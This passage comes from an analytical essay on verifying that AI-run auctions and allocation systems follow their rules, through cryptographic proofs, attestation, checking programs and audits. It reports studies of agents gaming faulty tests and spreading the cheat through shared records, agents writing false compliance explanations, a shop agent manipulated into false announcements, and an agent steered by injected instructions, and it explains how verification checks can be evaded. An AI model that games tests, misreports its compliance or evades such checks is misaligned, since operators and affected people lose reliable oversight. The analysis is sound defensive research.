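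|---|---|---|
| Pedersen commitments to bids | yes | not from the commitments |
| Hidden-price example | yes | no |
| General method for hidden rules | possibly | possibly |
| Encryption of bids on their way to the operator | not from this alone | yes |

An operator can restore binding for its next auction by switching to a method that still works, but nothing can make an exposed bid secret again. Rivals may still learn from a phone company's old bids how it values frequencies. The US National Security Agency has a similar concern about government secrets, and warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

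Moving to newer methods does not remove the uncertainty. In November 2026, Anthropic released separate results on lattices, which underlie several of the new standards and learning with errors. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new attack on some lattices with extra algebraic structure. The attack needs a large quantum computer and is far from practical. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems that use lattices without that structure, and no better attack that runs on ordinary computers.

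The group recommends systems whose parts can be replaced quickly, and hybrids of methods with different mathematical foundations. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) likewise treats the ability to switch algorithms as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one of them.

If Ella uses a hybrid commitment, committing to the same bid with two different methods, she can't change the bid unless both stop binding, but an attacker can read it if either stops hiding. She can avoid this trade-off by using two methods that, like the Pedersen scheme, hide the bid no matter how much computing power an attacker has.

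## What following a rule means for a learned model

A result can be proved to follow a rule only if the rule determines what the result should be. "The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid" determines the result for any list of bids without ties, but "Give priority to urgent cases" leaves it open. What counts as a deviation also depends on whether an AI model runs fixed code, supplies a score that the rule uses, or applies a rule written in ordinary language.

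### Fixed code

If the rule is a program, each set of reports has one correct result, and any other result is a deviation, whether the operator cheated, misread a bid or ran the wrong file.

This assumes that the program computes the result. A model told to run deferred acceptance may instead work through the rounds in text, as a person would on paper. In *Matching Markets Meet LLMs*, Hosseini, Khanna and Singh (2025) asked seven models to find stable matchings, in some trials with step-by-step instructions for deferred acceptance. With 50 participants on each side and random preferences, six of the models never succeeded, and the best succeeded 8% of the time. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do much better. But some of the wrong answers gave every participant exactly one match, so a participant would see nothing odd in the result.

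A model that writes and runs a program makes fewer slips, but it may still fill gaps in the rule with its own assumptions. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested four models on questions that people's rankings did not settle. If Ana ranks four items, for example, her ranking doesn't show whether she would prefer her first and fourth choices together or her second and third. In cases like this, all four models nearly always chose the bundle with the top item and seldom flagged the choice as an assumption. When the models could write code, they built the assumption into the program and got every such question wrong. Such a program would consistently apply a rule that nobody had announced.

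Models can break rules that they have only read. In *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), five models traded with simulated money in live markets for 30 days, under rules such as a limit on holdings in one asset. Their pass rates on the strict rules ranged from 61% to 89%. Many breaches came from miscalculating, for example, how a new order would add to existing holdings.

In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to explain why each order complied with the rules, then checked the order with a separate program. The program rejected 8.9% of the orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi K3. Some rejections depended on data missing from the agents' instructions, but with that data supplied, the program still rejected 7.8% of Astra's orders and 12.3% of Fable's. In an earlier run, another model wrote that a price had risen 15.4%, past the 10%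 limit, then tried to sell at that price and wrote that the order complied. Such explanations can also mislead a checker. When Claude Fable audited other agents' orders, it accepted more forbidden orders if it could read the trader's reasons.

Agents with rules in their code seem to do better. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026), four such agents kept 97.5% of their losses within the declared budgets and broke a position limit once. The markets and rules differed, so the figures are not directly comparable. None of these agents divided anything among competing people, either. An operator can still copy the arrangement in *ReguSim*. For example, a school district could let a model handle the applications and have a short program check that the matching is stable before any letters go out.

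### Learned scores

In the earlier advertising example, a bid of $2 a click with a predicted click rate of 5% scored 0.10 and beat a bid of $3 with a predicted rate of 2%, which scored 0.06. Suppose the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, which is $1.20 a click. If the operator quietly raises the rival's predicted rate to 3%, the rival's score becomes 0.09 and the winner pays $1.80. The operator has still ranked the ads correctly and used the right price formula, but it collects 50% more per click.

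Whether this is a deviation depends on how the rule describes the prediction.

| The rule calls the prediction | What counts as a deviation | How an outsider could tell |
|---|---|---|
| "our estimate of the click rate" | almost nothing | there is little to check |
| the output of a named model on listed inputs | any other number | by running that model on those inputs |
| the probability of a click | a slanted estimate | by comparing predictions with clicks |

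The last comparison can miss favouritism if it uses averages. Suppose two ads appear equally often and have true click rates of 5% and 3%, and the operator predicts 4% for both. The predictions are right on average, but they can make the wrong ad win. If the first advertiser bids $2 and the second bids $3, their scores (bid times click rate) should be 0.10 and 0.09, but the operator's predictions make them 0.08 and 0.12. An auditor would have to check each ad separately, which takes a lot of data. After 1,000 showings, an ad with a true rate of 5% can easily have an observed rate anywhere from 3.6% to 6.4%.

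Google could adjust its search-ad auctions in this way. In trial slides from the US Department of Justice, a Google executive confirms that the company had "pricing knobs or tunings" that could affect ad prices. The Current reports that the judge described one of them, squashing, as raising the runner-up's bid so that the winner pays more. According to PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling*, the court found that Google raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for ordinary auction "noise".

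The case was about monopoly, and it isn't clear that Google broke any of its stated rules. If a rule lists the factors in a score without giving their weights, the operator can change the weights and still follow the rule.

### Plain-language rules

Suppose the laboratory with the shared computer replaces "first come, first served" with "give priority to urgent jobs". The most urgent job could be the one with the nearest deadline or the one whose delay would do the most harm.

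| | Nearest deadline | Most harm from delay | Job the operator runs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Farid | Iris | Iris |
| Tuesday | Iris | Gita | Iris |

The operator can defend each choice, because on each day Iris's job is the most urgent under one of the readings. But neither reading would put her first on both days. It therefore makes sense to say that an operator deviates from a plain-language rule if no reasonable reading of the rule, applied to every case, would have produced the operator's results.

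This kind of deviation is hard for participants to notice. When the rule is fixed code, an outcome has an innocent explanation only if some set of reports from the other participants would have produced it. A plain-language rule also allows explanations based on how the operator reads the rule, so Farid can suppose that the operator looks at harm, and Gita that it looks at deadlines.

Reasonable readings can differ a lot. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, had five models judge whether chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic wrote for Claude. For 20 of the rules, the models failed to agree in more than half of the conversations. They measure disagreement by entropy,

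*D* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log *P*(*y*),

where *P*(*y*) is the share of interpreters who reach judgment *y*. With logarithms to base 2, *D* is 0 if all five models agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two.

On the five most disputed rules, the models usually disagreed less when they were also given an instruction on how to interpret the rule, adapted from principles courts use to read statutes. The instructions that helped varied by rule. These rules were vaguer than most allocation rules, and one required replies that "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". Agreement doesn't prove that an interpretation is right, since five models may make the same mistake. An operator can help more by publishing its interpretation. If the laboratory announces that "urgent" means the nearest deadline, anyone with the list of deadlines can work out who should have gone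 first on both days.

### Hidden instructions, updates and repeat runs

An operator may give its model instructions that participants never see. If the stated rule is fixed code, any hidden instruction that changes a result is a deviation. For a plain-language rule, a useful test is whether the operator could publish the instruction next to the rule without contradicting it. "Treat the nearest deadline as the most urgent" passes, although participants would have benefited from knowing it. "When in doubt, favour long-standing customers" fails, even if someone could defend each result on its own, because the rule doesn't mention long-standing customers.

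The test does not catch everything, because an instruction can change how often a model breaks a rule without contradicting the rule. Luo and colleagues told some trading agents to be aggressive and others to be conservative, under the same market rules. The program rejected 14.6% of orders from the aggressive Astra agents and 3.2% of orders from the conservative ones. The two groups faced different price histories, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap.

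One sentence had a large effect on whether coding agents cheated in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. Their instructions forbade cheating and told them to report any task they could not complete properly. Of 68 agents that worked alone and also read that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 cheated. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents cheated, though these worked in teams.

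Model updates raise a different problem. Suppose a housing office uses a model to assess applications and replaces it in March. Two families with identical files may get different answers in February and April. If the office promised to use a particular version all year, the replacement breaks that promise. If it promised to use "our current model", it has kept its word, but it could time an update to help somebody whose file it has already seen. To rule this out, the office has to commit to a version before applications open, just as an auctioneer can commit to a secret reserve price before bidding starts.

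Keeping the model version fixed may not be enough if the model also reads a record of past decisions. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents whose models did not change during the tests. In the main series, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards. Models differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

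These agents had a task they could not pass honestly, and operators are not normally in that position. The nearest parallel is a group of agents that handle cases, share a record of earlier ones, and must get each decision past an automatic check. One bad shortcut that passed the check could become their usual practice without any update or instruction. For such a system, the office would have to fix both the model version and what goes into the record.

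A model can also give different answers to the same case. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had two small models compare pairs of real homeless households in St. Louis and choose the one in greater need. They combined each model's answers into a ranking, then repeated the process. The correlation between a model's two rankings was between 0.03 and 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Each run appears to have used its own random sample of pairs, which may account for part of the difference. Larger models, tested on ten pairs, mostly chose the same household each time.

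If the rule allows for chance, two different answers can both follow it, so an operator could rerun the model until it produces an answer the operator likes. Suppose a household has a 10% chance of coming first in any one run. An operator that wants to help that household and can run the model ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one ranking with the household on top, and every such ranking is a genuine output. The rule therefore has to state the number of runs and how the operator will combine them, and someone has to check that no other runs took place.

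### An operator whose aim nobody knows

Whether an auction is credible depends on what the operator wants, which Akbarpour and Li assume is revenue. An AI operator may deviate from the rules for other reasons, such as an error, an instruction or an aim it picked up in training.

We can widen the definition to cover this. Let *U* be the set of aims the operator might have. Each aim is a function *u*(*v*, *x*) that gives how much result *x* is worth to the operator when the participants' values are *v*. A mechanism is credible for *U* if no safe deviation raises the average of any *u* in *U*.

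If *U* contains only revenue, this is ordinary credibility. If *U* contains every possible aim, the mechanism must be transparent, meaning that it has no safe deviation, because any deviation would serve some aim. Only this extreme version also covers errors, since a faulty program could deviate in any way. But few good matching rules are transparent, and the first-price auction is not transparent either, because an operator can secretly favour a lower bidder. Credibility therefore applies to an AI operator only to the extent that people can rule out other aims.

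One reply is that the operator's owner still has a known interest. If a model sells to Dov for 2.5 when Ella bid 5, the company that runs the auction loses 2.5. It can see all the bids, so it can find the mistake and correct or replace the model. On this view, the model is only a tool, and the owner is the real operator in Akbarpour and Li's sense.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) gives this reply some support. A version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and staff talked it into selling goods, notably tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it do business like a friend who wants to be nice. In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, showed the shopkeeper what it had paid for its stock, and made it research prices and delivery times before answering a request. It also added an AI manager. Discounts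 fell by about 80%, and weeks with negative profit margins became rare.

The manager itself was less useful. It ran on the same model, approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and tripled the number of refunds. Customers could also still manipulate the shopkeeper. When the shopkeeper held a vote on a name for the manager, one employee convinced it, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". After someone suggested changing this to "Big Mihir", the shopkeeper announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive.

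The shop had no announced pricing rule, so the discounts were not deviations in the sense used here. The vote is closer to an allocation system, because the model had to collect reports and apply a rule to them. It accepted votes without evidence that they had been cast, then announced the result of a different election. Anthropic stepped in because it had already chosen a manager, but an owner with no stake in the result might have accepted it.

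Even an owner with a stake in the result may have little reason to look for small favours. Suppose Ella and Dov each bid half their value in repeated first-price auctions, so that their bids are spread evenly between 0 and 5. The model slightly favours Dov, letting him win whenever his bid is less than 0.50 below Ella's. He then wrongly wins 9.5% of the auctions, almost a fifth of those Ella should have won, but the owner's average revenue falls by only 0.7%, from 3.33 to 3.31. In a second-price auction, a model that learns to overcharge the winner makes the owner richer, so the owner's interest gives bidders no protection. A school district loses no revenue when the wrong child gets a place.

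Owners may also worry about their reputation, but only if participants notice that something is wrong. In the run of Project Deal that counted, Claude agents traded belongings for 69 Anthropic employees and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market with the same people and goods. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

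People with the weaker model, Haiku, did worse than people with Opus. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. A broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Yet participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

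The agents in Project Deal traded goods, and no operator allocated the goods by a rule. But Anthropic secretly decided who got the better model, much as an operator might favour some participants. The people who did worse could not tell, even though they saw their results from all four markets and a real participant would see only one. An owner that checked its model only after participants complained would therefore have had little reason to check it.

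## Proving which code or model produced the outcome

Suppose the housing office commits to a model in January and promises to use it all year. A rejected family may want evidence that this model assessed its file, rather than a later version or a member of staff. An execution proof is evidence that a particular program or model, run on particular inputs, produced a particular output.

### What the claim has to include

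In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) spells out such a claim for a language model. The claim uses a commitment to identify the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. It also specifies the settings, the full input, the full output and a random number chosen by the person who will check the proof.

The checker needs a commitment to the model's weights, the full input and the generation settings, because leaving out any of them would let the operator cheat. The commitment has to come from the model's publisher, or from someone who recomputes it from the public weights, because an operator that supplied it could commit to a doctored model. Without the full input, the checker could miss a hidden instruction added by the operator. The settings include a rule for when the model stops writing, without which the operator could cut "Approve, unless the family already has a flat" after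 the first word.

The checker's random number determines the model's random choices, so the operator can't keep rerunning the model to get an answer the operator likes. The operator could still falsely claim that the system had failed and ask the family to apply again with a new number. Solberg suggests counting such claims.

### Why running the model again is not enough

If the model is public, the family could run it on the same file and compare the results. But two runs of the same model on the same file often differ, because computers round as they add and the order of the additions affects the rounding. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, since each sum rounds back down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many additions at once, in an order that can depend on the type of chip and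 how many other requests it is handling.

Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that rounding seldom changes which token comes next, but it can when two tokens are almost equally likely, and the rest of the text may then differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input produced 80 different texts, even though the testers had switched off all deliberate randomness.

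Operators can remove these differences on a single type of chip by using software that always adds in the same order. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes generating text at full speed, checking it, and going back whenever the check finds a mismatch. But when the operator and the checker use different machines, the checker has to tolerate some differences.

Karvonen and colleagues measure the disagreement. The model gives each possible next token *i* a score *ℓ*ᵢ. The software adds random noise *g*ᵢ, multiplied by a setting *T* called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. If both sides generate the noise from the same starting number, more than 98% of their tokens match. For the others, the checker calculates

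*δ* = (*ℓ*ₐ + *Tg*ₐ) − (*ℓ*ₓ + *Tg*ₓ),

where *a* is the token the checker would have picked and *x* is the one the operator reported. The checker averages *δ* over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold based on honest machines. With 300 tokens, this almost perfectly separated honest runs from runs of a model whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits each. When the honest machines included two types of GPU, the threshold had to be looser, and for one model a small change in temperature became hard to detect.

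An operator can cheat within the tolerance. Suppose the laboratory's model has to choose whether Farid or Iris goes first. One machine gives Farid a score of 12.31 and Iris 12.30, and another gives the reverse. The checker has to accept both answers, so the operator can choose the one it prefers. The operator could also reword the prompt until it produced a near tie like this. Averaging over hundreds of tokens helps little when the allocation depends on a single token.

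Another approach is to record fingerprints of the model's internal values. *TOPLOC* needs only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that fingerprints can't prove the model wrote the text. An operator could write "Iris goes first" itself, run the sentence through the model, and record genuine fingerprints.

### Turning a neural network into equations

A cryptographic proof needs no tolerance if the model uses only whole numbers and fixed rounding rules, because every machine then gets exactly the same result. The operator proves that each step of the calculation follows from the one before.

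A neural network mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds the results. If the inputs are 3 and 2 and the weights are 4 and −5, the output is 4 × 3 − 5 × 2 = 2, an equation that a proof can use directly. As in the earlier examples, the proof system checks only remainders after division by a prime. If the prime were 23, an operator could pass off a sum of 25 as 2. Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and proves that no sum gets that large.

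Proof systems can check many multiplications together. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers takes a billion multiplications. To check the answer, you can use random multipliers to combine the first table's rows into one row, then multiply that row by the second table. The result should equal the answer's rows combined with the same multipliers. This takes about three million multiplications, and a wrong answer will almost certainly fail the check. Sable uses a more elaborate version of this method.

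Between these multiplications, the network applies functions that are harder to prove. One of the simplest, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. No short formula made of additions and multiplications does this. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes the usual solution, a public table of permitted input-output pairs, such as (−7, 0) and (2, 2). The operator proves that the input and output of each ReLU step form a pair in the table.

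Softmax turns a list of scores into shares that add up to 1, which requires exponentials and a division. Sable looks up the exponentials in a table of more than eight million rounded values. A proof for 4,096 tokens requires 108 billion lookups in all. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a model was trained, softmax took 56% to 64% of the proving time for models with one to two billion parameters. Their linear layers, which contain most of the weights, took only four to six seconds.

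### What these proofs cost

In 2025, Qu, Sun and colleagues presented *zkGPT*, which proves runs of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Systems from 2026 handle models hundreds or thousands of times larger. They include Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve, for which Solberg and *Maverick* (2026) report the figures below.

| System | Parameters in the model | What one proof covers | Time to make the proof | Keeps the weights secret? |
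|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | 0.12 billion | one run | 22 seconds on a 16-core processor | yes |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one GPU | no |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | one token after a prompt of 1,024 | 59 seconds on one GPU | yes |

Making a proof with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same whole-number model, and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. A housing office with 1,000 files of that length could prove every assessment for about $64, using one GPU for 26 hours. An ordinary processor core can check each proof in 19 seconds.

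As recently as November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues repeated an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply would take 18 days. That estimate multiplied the time needed to prove one pass through a model by the number of tokens. Solberg proves a single pass over the whole text, which is possible because the reply already exists when the proof begins. Longer texts still take more time per token, since softmax compares each token with all the earlier ones. Proving one text of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds, while proving four texts of 4,096 tokens took 253 seconds in total.

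FlashProve normally proves one token, which is enough if the model answers only yes or no. If the model writes out its reasons first, the proof treats them as part of the input, so the operator could have written them itself. FlashProve can also check every token of a reply, but by a looser test.

Another difference is that each Sable proof reveals a few of the numbers from which the weights can be calculated, so after about 19,000 proofs an outsider could recover the whole model. Solberg therefore recommends it only for models whose weights are already public. The checker also needs the full input. If the housing model compares families with each other, a family would have to read the other families' files to check the proof, so an auditor would have to do it instead.

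Converting a model to whole numbers also changes its answers. The whole-number version in Solberg's proofs chose a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions in a standard text, although its score on a broad knowledge test was only slightly lower, at 81.8% compared with 83.2%. The office would have to use the whole-number version for its real decisions, because a proof about that version is not evidence about the original's decisions. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to prove ordinary runs without converting the model. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU.

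A checker who is online while the model runs can avoid most of the overhead. *Maverick* lets a small computer delegate the large multiplications to a server and check the answers using random combinations of the model's weights, which it prepares beforehand. For a model with 401 billion parameters, the small computer stores 3.3 gigabytes instead of about 400. The server does no extra work, but an auditor who arrives a year later can't use this method.

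### Checking a random sample of the calculation

Checking only part of a run takes even less computation. In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the operator commits to the values that pass between the model's layers before knowing which ones the checker will ask about. The checker then picks values from some of the layers. The operator opens those values and the ones they depend on, and the checker recalculates each from the model's weights, allowing for rounding.

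Suppose a fraction *ρ* of the values in one layer are wrong by more than the tolerance. If the checker picks that layer with probability *p* and opens *k* of its values at random, the chance that the false run passes is at most

1 − *p*[1 − (1 − *ρ*)ᵏ],

apart from a negligible chance of breaking the commitment. With *p* = 1/2, *k* = 300 and 1% of the values wrong, the checker catches the operator at least 47% of the time. If only one value in 10,000 is wrong, the guarantee falls to 1.5%. An operator can keep the number of wrong values low by altering a few of them in one layer and calculating everything after that correctly. If the decision is close, a few may be enough.

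In tests on a model with 13 billion parameters, the method detected 96% of attacks, which included adding noise to the model and tampering with prompts. *TOPLOC* detected 83% of the same attacks. Committing and answering the checker's questions added 0.1 seconds (0.97%) to a run of about 10 seconds, and the checker needed 12 milliseconds.

The choice of layers matters if the operator knows how the checker chooses. Baser and colleagues considered always checking the layers with the most influence on the output. An operator could then tamper with the other layers and never be caught, though only 4% of the simulated attacks both escaped detection and changed the output. When the checker chose at random, 20% of attacks escaped, and 11% both escaped and changed the output.

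These odds are good against an operator that uses a cheaper model for every case to save money, because it would have to escape detection every time. They protect less against an official who wants to help one family and may accept a small risk of being caught.

### Secure processors

A secure processor runs a program in encrypted memory that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change. When the program starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The signed fingerprint is called an attestation. The family can compare the fingerprint with that of the published program and use the chip maker's certificates to check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

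*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how NVIDIA's GPUs do this. The factory builds a secret into each chip, and the chip mixes it with a fingerprint of its basic software to produce the signing key, so altered software would produce a different key. A chain of five certificates connects the key to NVIDIA. A large model usually needs an ordinary processor as well, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the checker verifies an attestation from each. The connection between the two chips is encrypted.

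An attestation covers the software the machine loaded at startup. To prove which model produced one family's assessment, that software must also check the model's weights against the published commitment and sign the input together with the output.

Gebele, Mutzel and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Chain Sealed-Bid Auctions Using Confidential Compute Blockchains*, use secure processors for an auction of a digital item:

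1. The program in the secure processor creates an account on a public blockchain, and the seller transfers the item to it.
2. Each bidder asks for her own account. The program sends her its address in encrypted form, and she pays her bid into it. To everyone else, this looks like an ordinary payment.
3. After the deadline, the program looks up how much each account held at the deadline and ignores later payments.
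4. It signs one transfer that gives the item to the highest bidder and others that return the losers' money. Anyone can submit these to the blockchain.

The commitment auctions needed fines because a bidder, or an operator with a fake bid, could refuse to reveal the bid. Here the program already controls the money, so nobody has to reveal a bid and the auction needs no fines. The transfers at the end make all the accounts public, so anyone can check that the highest bid won.

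The design depends heavily on the chip. Gebele and colleagues warn that an attacker who breaks into a single secure processor would get the keys to all the accounts and might be able to steal all the money. Researchers have extracted secrets from Intel's SGX processors, caused errors in their calculations and forged their attestations. The program also relies on outside services to report the account balances, and several of them could collude to report false ones. The prototype only simulated the secure hardware.

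Bidders must therefore trust that the maker designed the chip correctly, protects its signing keys and never certifies a false device, and that nobody has tampered with the chip. *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for attesting facts about large models, excludes physical attacks such as tapping the connections to memory. The operator often owns the machine and so has the access needed to try one. Attestation doesn't show where the machine is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes, so a remote checker can't tell whether it is in a guarded data centre or the operator's office.

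### A valid proof of a wrong answer

All these methods can show that a model ran, but not that its answer followed the rule, unless the rule is to use whatever the model produces.

If an advertising auction's rules require it to take predicted click rates from a named model with listed inputs, an execution proof would expose an operator that raised a rival's predicted rate to increase the winner's price.

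Such a proof would not help with the models that failed to find stable matchings in the study by Hosseini and colleagues, because an operator could have produced a valid proof for every failure. An applicant might also write "Rank this household first" in her file. If the model follows that instruction, the proof will show that the right model read the right file and put her household first. If the rule is ambiguous, the proof can't show which reading is correct.

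### Letting a small program decide

An operator can instead let the model suggest actions and have a small program check each one before it takes effect. Nobody then needs to prove how the model reached its suggestions.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) develops this idea for agents that act on someone's behalf. The parties first write their agreement in a precise language. The agent then works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, which controls every tool the agent can use. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps the agreement under every outcome allowed by the Airlock's description of the tool. A small program checks the proof, and the action goes ahead only if the proof is correct.

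In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agreement limits spending to €2,000 including fees, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agent send the passport only to the consulate. The agency will receive €300 when everything is done.

The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests a rating twice and gets 5 both times. It then books a hotel rated 8 for €900. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address, and the Airlock blocks that too. Neither blocked action has a valid proof, so the Airlock can stop them without identifying the commission as a bribe or the email as a trick.

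The guarantee holds for any agent, even a malicious one, but it covers only what is in the description of the tools. If a hotel can add a charge that the description leaves out, the trip may cost more than €2,000. The parties also have to trust the proof checker and the Airlock's software, which they verify by attestation, so they may still depend on a chip maker. Some terms also need judgement, such as the hotel ratings, which come from a model and prompt that both parties chose in advance. The agreement treats those ratings as true. An execution proof could show that the chosen model produced a rating, but not that the rating was sensible.

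The same approach works for an allocation rule. Suppose the laboratory announces that no one with a lower score is served first. If *W* is the set of people waiting and *s*ᵢ is the score of person *i*, the program lets the model start that person's job only if

*s*ᵢ ≥ *s*ⱼ for every *j* in *W*.

Farid has 70 points, Gita 85, Hugo 60 and Iris 40. If the model proposes Iris, the program compares her score with the others and rejects her. It accepts Gita, and then Farid. The model doesn't need to supply a proof for a check this simple, but it would for a rule such as "every job must still be able to finish by its deadline". The model would have to find a schedule that works for all the remaining jobs, which can be hard, while the program would only have to check that schedule.

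The check is only as good as its coverage:

- If the operator leaves Gita off the list, the program will accept Farid first. Outside stamps like those proposed for the laboratory's queue would help to prove that she was waiting.
- If the operator gives Iris 90 points, the program will put her first. A model that produces the scores needs its own check.
- If staff can start a job by hand, they can bypass the program altogether.
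- If two people have the same score, the rule allows either order, so the operator can favour a friend unless it also announces how to break ties.

The list may also change after the model reads it. If Gita submits her job before Farid's starts, the model's suggestion is out of date. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a checking program that locks the relevant data, compares it with what the model saw, and keeps it locked until the action is complete. In tests, the prototype stopped every deliberately introduced error of this kind and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds to each action. But it can check only the conditions that someone has written down.

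When everyone's score is different, the rule permits only one choice at each step, so the program could make the decision without the model. A model is more useful when the rule permits more than one choice, for example when several jobs can run at once and the operator wants to keep the machine busy without serving anyone ahead of someone with a higher score.

| Method | Cost | Secrecy | What people have to trust | What it shows |
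|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof of the run | 41 to 50 times an ordinary run in Sable | the checker sees the input, and only some systems hide the weights | the cryptography and the source of the model's commitment | a whole-number version of the model gave this output |
| Random sample of the run | about 1% more than an ordinary run | the checker sees the values it opens | the cryptographic setup and the random choice of values | a false run would probably have failed, unless its errors were small or few |
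| Attestation | special hardware, but no proof to compute | the machine's owner should not see the data | the chip, its maker and the absence of tampering | this program was running and signed the output |
| Small checking program | about 3 milliseconds per action in He and Yu's prototype | the program needs the data that the rule uses | the program, its data and its control over every action | every action it allowed kept the written rule |

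Participants still need evidence that the operator used the checking program. The operator can attest the program or give a zero-knowledge proof of its result. Such a proof is much easier to produce than a proof of the model's run, because checking four scores takes three comparisons, while running a large model takes billions of steps. If the waiting people have committed to their scores, the proof can also keep those scores secret. Farid would then learn that nobody with a lower score went ahead of him, without learning Gita's score or which model made the suggestion.

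## Audits by records, re-runs, samples and test participants

Most operators give participants no proofs. Participants may still be able to rely on an audit, a check by someone who sees more than any one participant does. An auditor might read every report, inspect the operator's files or enter the system under an invented name. Her findings depend on which records exist and on whether she looks where somebody broke the rule.

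### A lottery with a side door

The parks department in Washington, D.C., runs summer camps for children aged 3 to 13. Until 2022 it sold places first come, first served, and the popular camps filled within minutes. In 2023 it switched to a lottery and told families that its software chose the children "entirely and exclusively". The Office of the District of Columbia Auditor's *Lottery Made Summer Camp More Equitable* (2025) examined the 2023 and 2024 lotteries.

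Staff had entered 20% of enrolments by hand in 2023 and 7% in 2024. Many of these entries had an ordinary reason, such as in 2023, when staff used spreadsheets to place siblings together and work through the waiting list. But some manual entries bypassed both the lottery and the waiting list. The auditors took a sample and found no notes explaining the entries. Staff could not remember the reasons, and some of those who had made the entries had left. The auditors therefore couldn't tell which entries were favours.

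They also compared the camp data with a list of the department's employees, which they got from the city's human resources department. After each draw, managers had emailed employees to offer help with registering their own children. In 2024 the email went out a week before the waiting list opened to the public, and ten employees received 35 manually assigned places before it opened.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
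|---|---|---|
| Employees who wanted places | 40 | 41 |
| Share of them who got at least one | 85% | 66% |
| Share of other households that got at least one | 62% | 53% |

With so few employees, the gap in 2024 could be luck, but the dates of the manual entries can't be.

The auditors also found at least 34 children who were entered more than once in 2024 through different household accounts. The published rules did not forbid this, so the department followed its rules when it drew from those entries, even though these children had a better chance than others.

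No family could have discovered from its own result that places were given as favours after the draw. The auditors do not list a re-run of the draw among their methods, and even a perfect one would have shown only that the software drew the winners correctly. To detect such favours, an audit has to follow each place from the draw to the child who ends up with it.

A yearly audit of Washington's school lottery looks for students whom schools enrolled without an offer or an application. My School DC's *Common Lottery Board Quarterly Meeting* (2025) reports that the audit found 321 such students for 2017–18 and 72 for 2024–25. In 223 of the earlier cases and 21 of the later ones, the waiting list was long enough that the school had probably given away another child's place. My School DC's *Common Lottery Board Quarterly Meeting* (2026) reports that such cases had fallen below 0.1% of enrolments.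 The audit's stated objectives cover what schools did with the lottery's results, but not whether the lottery program computed those results correctly.

### Receipts and one published number

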